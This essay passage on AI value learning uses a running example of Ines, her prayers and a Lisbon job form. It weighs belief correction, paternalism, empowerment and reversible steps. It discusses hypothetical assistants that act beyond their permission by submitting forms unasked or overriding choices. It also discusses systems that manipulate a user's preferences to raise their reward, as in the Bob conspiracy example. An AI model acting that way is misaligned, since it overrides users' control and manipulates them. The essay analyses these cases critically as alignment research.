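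Information alone won't correct such preferences, because a widow may know that doctors exist and still not think of herself as someone who sees one. The philosopher L. W. Sumner proposed counting only the values people hold autonomously. A critic objects that this test detects social pressure but misses attitudes with deeper psychological roots. The test is also hard for an outsider to apply. A nun who has taken a vow of poverty also wants little, and a system that "corrected" every modest want would treat her vocation as an injury. The system would learn more by making a real offer. The widow may well go to the doctor once there is a free clinic in her street, while the nun will turn down a salary. Even an offer can fail, since people who have long gone without sometimes refuse help they would later be glad of.

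### When a prayer rests on a disputed belief

The nun is one of many people whose wants depend on their faith. Over 80% of the world's population is religious to some degree, and religious aims fit badly into the usual methods of value learning. A Christian may want heaven above everything else, but no system can observe whether she gets there. Asking people to list their preferences also works poorly for a devout Buddhist who may be trying to have fewer of them.

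Suppose Ines's father has died, and she prays every night that his time in purgatory will be short. (Catholics believe that souls there are made ready for heaven, and that the prayers of the living help them.) She gives the assistant €300 and tells it to plan how to spend it on whatever matters most to her. A local parish would offer thirty Masses for her father for that sum, which could instead pay for physiotherapy for her mother's hip. The assistant's best guess is that purgatory doesn't exist. Should it assume so when it makes the plan?

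**It could correct the belief.** The assistant would plan for what Ines would want if she didn't believe in purgatory, which is the physiotherapy. This resembles giving Fred box B, except that Fred can open the boxes to check his belief, while nobody can check whether purgatory exists. Yudkowsky's answer to believers is that if some scripture is the source of all goodness, people who knew more would discover that, and CEV would reflect it. But this would happen only if the system's idea of knowing more could include what believers count as knowledge, such as revelation. If its designers accept only what a laboratory could confirm, they have already decided the matter. They may not notice, since many of them share a largely secular outlook. In a 2019 survey of effective altruists, a movement with close ties to AI safety research, 86% described themselves as atheist, agnostic or non-religious.

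It is also hard to remove one belief and leave everything else in place. In an online discussion of CEV in which Loynd took part, one commenter argued that extrapolation works only as far as a person's beliefs and desires can be separated. His example was the man behind Time Cube, a website which claimed that every day is really four days at once. The commenter thought that little of the man would be left without his delusions. One possible reply is that beliefs and desires needn't be separable in the person if the method of extrapolation is precise enough about what to change, but someone still has to choose the method. Ines isn't deluded in that way, but her prayer also depends on a belief. If there is no purgatory, she has no waiting father to help, so correcting her belief would remove her wish rather than give her a better way to fulfil it.

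Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition muddled if Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty. That indignation shows that Fred cares more about the diamond than about his guess. The term is harder to apply to a believer like Ines who won't discuss whether purgatory exists. Even if it doesn't, she won't find out in her lifetime, so the assistant can't predict a moment of regret that would show what she cares about more.

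Yudkowsky also tests CEV on people whose views are very different from his own. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and are honestly afraid of getting it wrong. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in their position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would ignore it. They could instead advise him to extrapolate everyone's wishes under conditions like those of CEV, which he might accept and which they could accept from him. They would agree to this because they expect people who know more to embrace Islam. Yudkowsky adds that he wouldn't want them to check the result and discover that "we'll all end up as atheists", because they might interfere.

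Yudkowsky's advice is fair in one way, since it names no religion and gives his own side no special vote. However, each side accepts the advice only because it expects to win. A believer who thought the machine would predict that she would give up her faith would have good reason to refuse, and by his own rule for friends, her refusal should settle the matter.

Some people who work on alignment would rather have an AI teach sound reasoning and let people give up their false beliefs themselves. The person who suggested this admits that nobody yet understands good reasoning well enough to do it, and expects that in practice we would get indoctrination instead. Persuasion is at least better than silent correction, because Ines can argue back.

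**The assistant could take the belief as given** and plan for the Masses. An atheist accountant routinely does much the same for religious clients without feeling that he has endorsed their theology. Critics object that the assistant would knowingly serve what it takes to be an error. They also fear that if assistants did this everywhere, people could become locked into their current beliefs.

That danger is smaller if the assistant answers honestly whenever Ines asks what it thinks. It also needn't accept every belief that comes with a faith. If the "parish" turns out to be a website that takes the money and never holds a Mass, the assistant should tell her at once. She has made the same kind of mistake as Fred, and her own priest would agree. The policy also doesn't cover cases where someone else could be harmed, such as when parents pray over a child with meningitis instead of calling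 a doctor.

**It could act only on what holds either way.** The assistant would look for something that Ines would want whether or not purgatory exists.

| Use of the €300 | If purgatory exists | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty Masses | Helps her father, as she hopes | Comforts Ines, but can't help him |
| Physiotherapy | Helps her mother | Helps her mother |
| Repairs to her father's grave | Honours him | Honours him |

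The physiotherapy and the grave repairs pass this test, but the Masses pass only if she would also want them for comfort or out of respect. The policy rejects whatever is worth doing only if the faith is true, which may be what the believer cares about most, so it is not neutral even though it takes no position on purgatory. Here it leaves her with the physiotherapy or the repairs, which an atheist might also have advised.

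It works much better for the Lisbon prayer, because Ines would presumably like the job whether or not God is listening. But correcting her belief could still misrepresent her wish. If she prays for Lisbon "if it is your will" and the assistant leaves God out, she seems to want the job unconditionally. An assistant that kept to the common ground would leave her condition in place and do only what she would welcome with or without her belief, such as reminding her of the deadline.

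So the third policy suits help that an assistant offers without being asked. When Ines has told it to use her own money for what matters to her, it should plan by her beliefs and correct only what she would recognise as mistakes. It may predict that she will leave the Church in ten years and regret the expense. Yudkowsky gave such distant selves more power to object than to direct, and the same caution makes sense here. The prediction is a reason to arrange the Masses a few at a time instead of committing her savings, but it doesn't justify sending the money to the physiotherapist.

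## Acting for someone without substituting the system's judgement

Even if the assistant spends Ines's €300 by her own beliefs, it has to decide which of them she would stand by and which she would call mistakes. A sceptic could argue that every system that acts for a person ends up judging for her, in three steps:

1. What a person says and does leaves open what she wants.
2. To close the gap, a system needs assumptions about how she goes wrong and about which of her wants count.
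3. Observing her can't supply those assumptions, so whoever does supply them is judging for her.

The premises are hard to dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a complete record of someone's behaviour is consistent with several accounts of what they want. A human secretary who understands what Ines wants must therefore also rely on assumptions that he didn't get from watching her.

Assumptions about how people make mistakes are easy to get wrong, especially when the person is still learning. If Ines has only applied for two jobs, a clumsy cover letter may show inexperience rather than indifference. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study learners whose choices improve over time. They prove guarantees for some methods in that setting and prove that other guarantees are impossible. Applying such a method to Ines would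 still require an assumption about how she learns.

Deciding which preferences count is harder still. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that when economists correct preferences for bias, or set aside choices made under "ancillary conditions", they use standards that don't come from the preferences themselves. Asking people directly doesn't avoid this, because someone has to choose which of endlessly many comparisons to ask about. To find out whether Ines values integrity, you might ask how she would trade truthfulness against kindness, but you need some idea of what integrity is to think of that question.

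However, "judging for her" can mean judging what she means or judging what is good for her. An interpreter in a doctor's surgery has to do the first when a patient says her heart is heavy, which could mean grief or chest pain. He may get it wrong, but the right answer is whatever she meant, and she can correct him. He does the second if he tones down her complaint because he thinks she will get better care by being polite. The sceptic's argument shows that an assistant can't avoid interpreting people, but not that it has to decide what is good for them.

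The line between the two isn't always clear. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* describes someone who values smoking only because she believes it hardly affects her health. She wants to smoke, but she wouldn't if she knew more, and no further fact about her shows which of these an AI should act on. The assistant can tell her about the risks and see what she does. That won't work for Ines's conflict between ambition and conscience, because she isn't missing any information. An assistant that acted on either would be taking sides, so it should leave that decision to her. In practice, then, a policy's neutrality depends on how many such decisions it takes away from the person and how easily she can take them back.

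### Soft and hard paternalism

*Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) quotes the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's definition of paternalism as interference with a person's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's welfare, interests or values. It also describes two ways of distinguishing soft paternalism from hard. For the philosopher Joel Feinberg, interference is hard if it overrides a competent adult's voluntary choice, and soft if the choice wasn't really voluntary. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe. An official with no time to warn him may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall in the river. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein instead calls paternalism soft if it leaves people free to choose.

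A compulsory waiting period shows the difference. It leaves people free to choose but delays those who have already thought the matter through. The table applies both tests to things an assistant might do.

| What the assistant does | Does it override a voluntary choice? | Can she still do as she likes? |
|---|---|---|
| Warns Ines that the Lisbon salary won't cover her rent | No | Yes |
| Lists jobs near her mother first, for Ines's own good | No, but it steers her | Yes |
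| Holds every email she writes after midnight until morning | Yes, if she had thought it through | Yes, after a delay |
| Refuses to send the application because it thinks she would be lonely | Yes | Yes, if she sends it herself |
| Deletes the draft for the same reason | Yes | Only by starting again |

By Dworkin's definition the warning isn't paternalism, because it doesn't interfere with anything she does. The model specification in *SIGMA* (2026) asks for this kind of behaviour. The model should make clear any risks that a user may have missed and then respect her choice, since she has to live with the result. (Refusing to help someone hurt a neighbour isn't paternalism either, because the reason for refusing is the neighbour.)

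Warnings may not be enough for a person in distress. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), on how language models respond to vulnerable people, describes a dilemma: doing what the person asks may help her harm herself, but overriding her loses her trust and encourages her to work around the system. It criticises developers for usually treating this as a choice between safety and autonomy and leaving the options in between largely unspecified. Holding an email until morning is one of those options.

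Feinberg's test also has a loophole. If the assistant believes that fear is keeping Ines from the form, it can say that her delay isn't voluntary and that sending the form for her is therefore only soft paternalism. But that argument relies on the same assumption about fear that had already swayed the assistant's estimate of what she wants. Mill's official also had the excuse that there was no time to speak, whereas the assistant has three weeks to talk to Ines.

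*Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI might resist someone's stated preferences for the sake of her longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing: individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions. The question of standing is difficult for a school or a health service, but when an adult is choosing her own job, it is hard to see who would have a better claim than she does.

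### Asking her, and showing her the mismatch

In the calculation for Ines's form, asking was the best choice across a wide range of beliefs about what she wants. The calculation deducted 1 point for asking a question, which may be too little. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, object that clarifying questions interrupt people and can make the help feel like a burden. They didn't measure this, but it is plausible for an assistant that hears its user all day. If it asks Ines about every wish she expresses, she will soon tap "yes" without reading, and her answer will hardly authorise anything.

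Questions can also change what people want, as the starting sums did in Burone and Leitner's survey. Kanwal and Tran (2026) note in *Constructive Alignment* that people favour a medical treatment more when a doctor tells them how many patients survive than when the doctor tells them how many die, though the odds are identical. People's preferences also vary with whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Careful wording can reduce this influence but not remove it, because every question has to be worded in some way.

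Sometimes a question also reveals that the assistant was listening. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), on inferring people's motives from their everyday computer use, describes the discomfort of being "perceived" by an AI as a risk in its own right. It calls for explicit consent and for research on when a system should voice what it has worked out. The assistant could ask only about the draft and not mention the prayer, but that would be slightly dishonest if the prayer prompted the question. It would be better for the assistant to ask, when she sets it up, what it may listen to and what it may bring up later. After that, asking her once at breakfast what she would like to do with the Lisbon draft is a very small imposition.

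An assistant could go further and point out a difference between what she says and what she does, then let her explain it. There is little direct evidence on how people react to this. Many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants revised lottery choices that broke their own rules, but none of the participants had anything private at stake.

The assistant's wording matters. Ines can check a statement like "You have opened this form nine times since the third of May", but "You're avoiding it because you're afraid" is a diagnosis, and *Behavior Latticing* warns that AI systems often phrase subjective judgements as if they were authoritative. The assistant also has to choose which mismatch to show. Setting her prayer beside the unfinished form suggests that she should get on with it, while setting it beside the four evenings a week she spends with her mother suggests that she doesn't really want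 to leave. The assistant could mention only the form and its deadline. The policy has worked equally well whether she responds by deleting the draft or sending it.

### Reversible steps and the latest instruction

An assistant that takes only steps Ines can undo will do less harm when it misjudges her. Some AI safety researchers have tried to build a preference for reversible steps into agents' goals. One measure, relative reachability, compares the situations an agent can still bring about after acting with those it could have brought about if it had done nothing. A robot that smashes a vase scores badly because it can't make the vase whole again.

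Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, point out that a person may lose control without changing the score on such measures, because a situation still counts as reachable when only somebody else can bring it about. If the assistant reorganises Ines's mail in a way that only it can reverse, the old order is still reachable, but she has to ask the assistant to restore it.

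Small reversible steps can also lead to an irreversible one. The assistant could fill in a copy of the form, which Ines could easily delete. But a finished application is easier to send, and people tend to accept whatever takes no effort. Doing nothing can also be irreversible, since the job will be gone after the deadline. Under this policy, the assistant may prepare the copy and remind Ines of the deadline, but may not submit anything.

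Following the latest explicit instruction requires less interpretation than any other policy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which it seems wrong. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. If the assistant always follows the latest instruction, Alice can't use it to bind herself. But she can't change her mind, even after her doctor tells her she is fine, if it always follows the original. The wording of the second request doesn't show whether she has relapsed or reconsidered.

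Alice could partly solve this problem by deciding in advance how she can cancel the rule, for instance by asking twice, a day apart. She would then have chosen the delay herself. But she has to foresee the problem, and most people give instructions without thinking about how they will cancel them.

Under this policy, the assistant does nothing in response to the prayer, because a petition to God is not an instruction to the assistant. The policy works less well if Ines has told the assistant never to send anything she hasn't read, and then says at two in the morning, "Oh, just send the thing." If the assistant follows the policy strictly, it sends an application she hasn't checked. It would be reasonable for the assistant to remind her of her rule once and then do as she says.

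### Widening her options

The economist Robert Sugden, who doubts that people have true preferences beneath their mistakes, has proposed judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people. On his opportunity criterion, it is good for a person to be able to get whatever she might want and be willing to pay for, even if her wants are inconsistent or change, so nobody has to work out what she really prefers. For an assistant, that would mean making options available to Ines without guessing which one she will choose.

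Machine learning researchers have a similar idea, called empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions affect what happens to her. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use the mutual information between her current action a and the situation s she ends up in later:

I(a; s) = the average of log [P(s | a) / P(s)].

A person's empowerment is zero if the future would be the same whatever she did. Suppose Ines stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room, and tries each door equally often. Her empowerment is 2 bits. If boxes block three of the doors, so that three of her four choices leave her in the hall, her empowerment falls to about 0.8 bits. An assistant can help her by moving the boxes, without knowing which room she wants.

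Myers and colleagues tested this in Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen, where the assistant helped a simulated cook. The table shows the rounded average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Assistant that empowers the cook | Assistant that infers what the cook wants | Assistant that acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72 | 60 | 59 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
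| Cramped Room | 91 | 39 | 69 |

In tests with no real people, an assistant that tried to infer the cook's wishes did much worse in the cramped room than one that moved at random. But an older way of estimating empowerment scored below random in all three kitchens, so the result depends on the estimation method as well as the assistant's aim.

The researchers also prove that, if the assistant looks far enough ahead, more empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for people's average reward. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over every situation that could arise, which is itself an assumption about what people want. The assistant avoids guessing Ines's goal by treating all goals as equally likely, including ones that hardly anybody has.

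This matters because people often want things that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues don't want an assistant to get in the way of a family deciding to have a child, even though the child will leave the family fewer places to go on holiday. If Ines moved to Lisbon, she would give up Sunday lunches with her mother and perhaps her flat. An assistant that valued only her range of options might help her get the offer and then discourage her from accepting it.

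The assistant might even send the form unasked, since an offer would give her one more option and she can always decline it. But if the assistant sends the form whatever she does, her decision about it no longer affects anything, and her empowerment on that point drops to zero. Which effect weighs more depends on how far ahead the assistant looks and which outcomes it counts, and a designer has to choose both.

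Ellis and colleagues adapted the idea to language models that help people write computer code. When a programmer is typing something predictable, her next few keystrokes hardly affect how the program turns out, so the assistant may as well type them. It should stop when she reaches a real decision. To train it, they took existing programs and picked the longest continuation that a language model still considered likely enough, in symbols the longest one for which

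−log P(continuation | text so far) < η.

A lower η makes the assistant stop sooner. In a blinded study, 18 people solved Python problems with the trained assistant and with an untrained model whose suggestions had a length limit, and 78% said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. It made fewer suggestions (208 per person against 333), and people accepted a slightly larger share of them (8.1% against 6.2%). The study was small. The untrained model's suggestions were also nearly twice as long, so some people may have preferred the trained assistant only because it interrupted them less.

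If Ines asks for help with the Lisbon form, the method suggests a good way to give it. The assistant could fill in her address, her degree and the dates of her last job, and stop at "Why do you want to work in Lisbon?" But once the form is complete, the most predictable next action is to press "submit", which is also the decision that matters most. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could automatically take actions that the person would predictably take. For anything sent in Ines's name, the agent would then be relying on a prediction that she would give permission, instead of her actual permission.

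Helping one person can also restrict another. Yang and colleagues trained assistants to empower a user in a grid world where a bystander pursued its own goals. The assistants could move boxes, and a misplaced box could block the way. In 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less influence with a trained assistant than with a reference assistant that wasn't trained to help the user. None of the assistants was trained to do this, and a more capable assistant didn't always do more harm. Similarly, Ines's assistant might hold three interview slots so that she can choose later, and leave Tomás, the other applicant, with none that he can make.

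### When the assistant can change what she wants

So far, Ines's wants have been there for the assistant to discover or leave alone. Carroll and colleagues consider what happens when a system can change them. They describe a person by a reward function R and a state of mind θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. When θ changes, so does her verdict on the same event. If a system tries to please her at every moment, it maximises

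R(event 1, judged in state θ₁) + R(event 2, judged in state θ₂) + …

and it can raise the total by changing θ.

Carroll and colleagues describe a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He rates the first round at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later round at +100. If doing nothing counts as 0, three rounds earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the total converts him. Relying on a person's original preferences isn't a general solution. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write poetry while he was miserable.

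They compare eight standards a system could use and find a fault in each.

| Whose verdict the system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | It can pay to change her early, as with Bob |
| Hers at the end | Any influence passes if it leaves her content |
| Hers at the start | She can't change her mind, and may end up like the poet |
| The one she would have had without the system | The system can't help her improve on that, and may still influence her badly |
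| Hers at each moment, with the system barred from altering how her wants develop | It may be able to do little or nothing |
| Hers about the next step only | Clickbait still works, because she clicks now and loses trust later |
| That of one version of her, picked as the correct one | Somebody has to pick it |
| That of every version she might become, none of which may think her worse off than if the system had done nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

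We can't distinguish manipulation from education by the mathematics alone. If the example involved exercise, which Bob hates until he is fit, instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could be the same, but many people would be glad that the system had persisted.

This undermines most of the policies, because they use what Ines says as a check on the assistant. If it asks her about Lisbon every morning and fills her evenings with pictures of flats, she may well eventually say yes. When it points out that she still hasn't applied, or follows her latest instruction to send the form, it is responding to a wish it helped create. Each picture was a reversible step, since she could have deleted it, but by now she wouldn't want to. The policy of widening her options relies less on her approval, but its measure depends on how she behaves, so an assistant could in principle improve its score by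 changing her habits.

People may also welcome the influence. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users' high ratings of potentially disempowering conversations could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, not only a weakness in short-term ratings. If Ines prefers to have an assistant run her life, telling her to decide for herself is also somewhat paternalistic.

Kanwal and Tran think it is a mistake to aim for no influence, since any tool makes some actions easier than others and so affects what people come to want. They also expect that a rule requiring every possible version of a person to approve an action would usually lead to inaction. Inaction is itself hard to define when an assistant has kept someone's diary for a year, because she has organised her life around the assistant.

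*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes stricter conditions for systems that have more power to shape people's preferences. These conditions include disclosure, ways to contest and reverse what the system does, and measures of well-being that don't come from the system. Ines's assistant could keep a log of what she had said about Lisbon before the assistant brought it up and how often it had done so, and show her the log before she decides. She wouldn't have to return to her earlier view, but she could see how much of her new one began with the assistant.

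### Should preferences be the target at all?

If people's preferences are unstable, hard to infer and open to influence, perhaps an AI should aim at something other than satisfying them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues against what it calls the "preferentist" approach. This approach models people as maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, takes expected utility as the standard of rationality, and aligns an AI with one person's preferences or everyone's combined. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* suggests that much of the field takes this approach by default. It reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. It also raises the concern that as developers replace human raters with language models, people will have fewer ways to dispute which values a system learns.

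*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists some of the standards it proposes in place of preferences. A good assistant doesn't presume to know what someone wants, and is wary of assuming that her preferences in one setting apply in another. When her options are too different to compare, it helps her understand them without claiming to know which is best. It recognises that her values can take priority over what she asks for in the moment, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, and may try to talk her out of harming someone in anger. The paper argues that developers already do something like this when they have raters judge answers by set criteria.

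Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use "thick" models of value, which record why something matters to a person and how it fits with the rest of her life. A plain ranking of Ines's priorities looks the same whether she puts her career first out of ambition or because her family expects it. With a thicker model, an assistant asked about health might work out that the user cares about "vitality and joy" rather than living as long as possible. Edelman and colleagues admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

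Kanwal and Tran keep the idea of improving people's well-being but limit how a system may change them. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. One limit is on the total conflict between these layers over time, and another is on how much the person, looking back at the end, would object to how things had gone. The second limit has the same weakness as Carroll and colleagues' final verdict, since a system could meet it by making the person easy to please, so they add separate limits on manipulation. The limit on conflict is also questionable. Ines may be torn between Lisbon and her mother because both matter to her, and an assistant that made her feel less torn would not necessarily have helped her.

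A defender of preferences has a good reply to these criticisms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concedes that an assistant must still learn what each user prefers, since no standard for good assistants specifies whether Ines likes an aisle seat. It also proposes that everyone affected negotiate those standards, and they would presumably bring preferences about the result. Thick models need somebody to separate real values from fads and addictions. Edelman and colleagues suggest starting from what most people would recognise as legitimate values, but that could exclude the values of a nun with a vow of poverty, or of anyone else whose values most people find strange. A preference may be a thin description of a person, but it is her own, and she can correct it without first persuading anyone that it counts as a value.

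The critics can answer that preferences alone don't determine what an assistant may do about them, and they seem right. Even if the assistant correctly predicted that Ines would be glad to find the application sent, a good assistant doesn't send letters in someone's name without permission. Defenders could describe this as one more preference, for having a say in what goes out under her name, but an assistant would then have to infer it separately for each user and would sometimes conclude that a user didn't have it. A rule that the assistant must get permission protects Ines from the first day, before the assistant knows anything about her. Her preferences still determine nearly everything else, including whether the assistant helps with the form and what the form should say about Lisbon.
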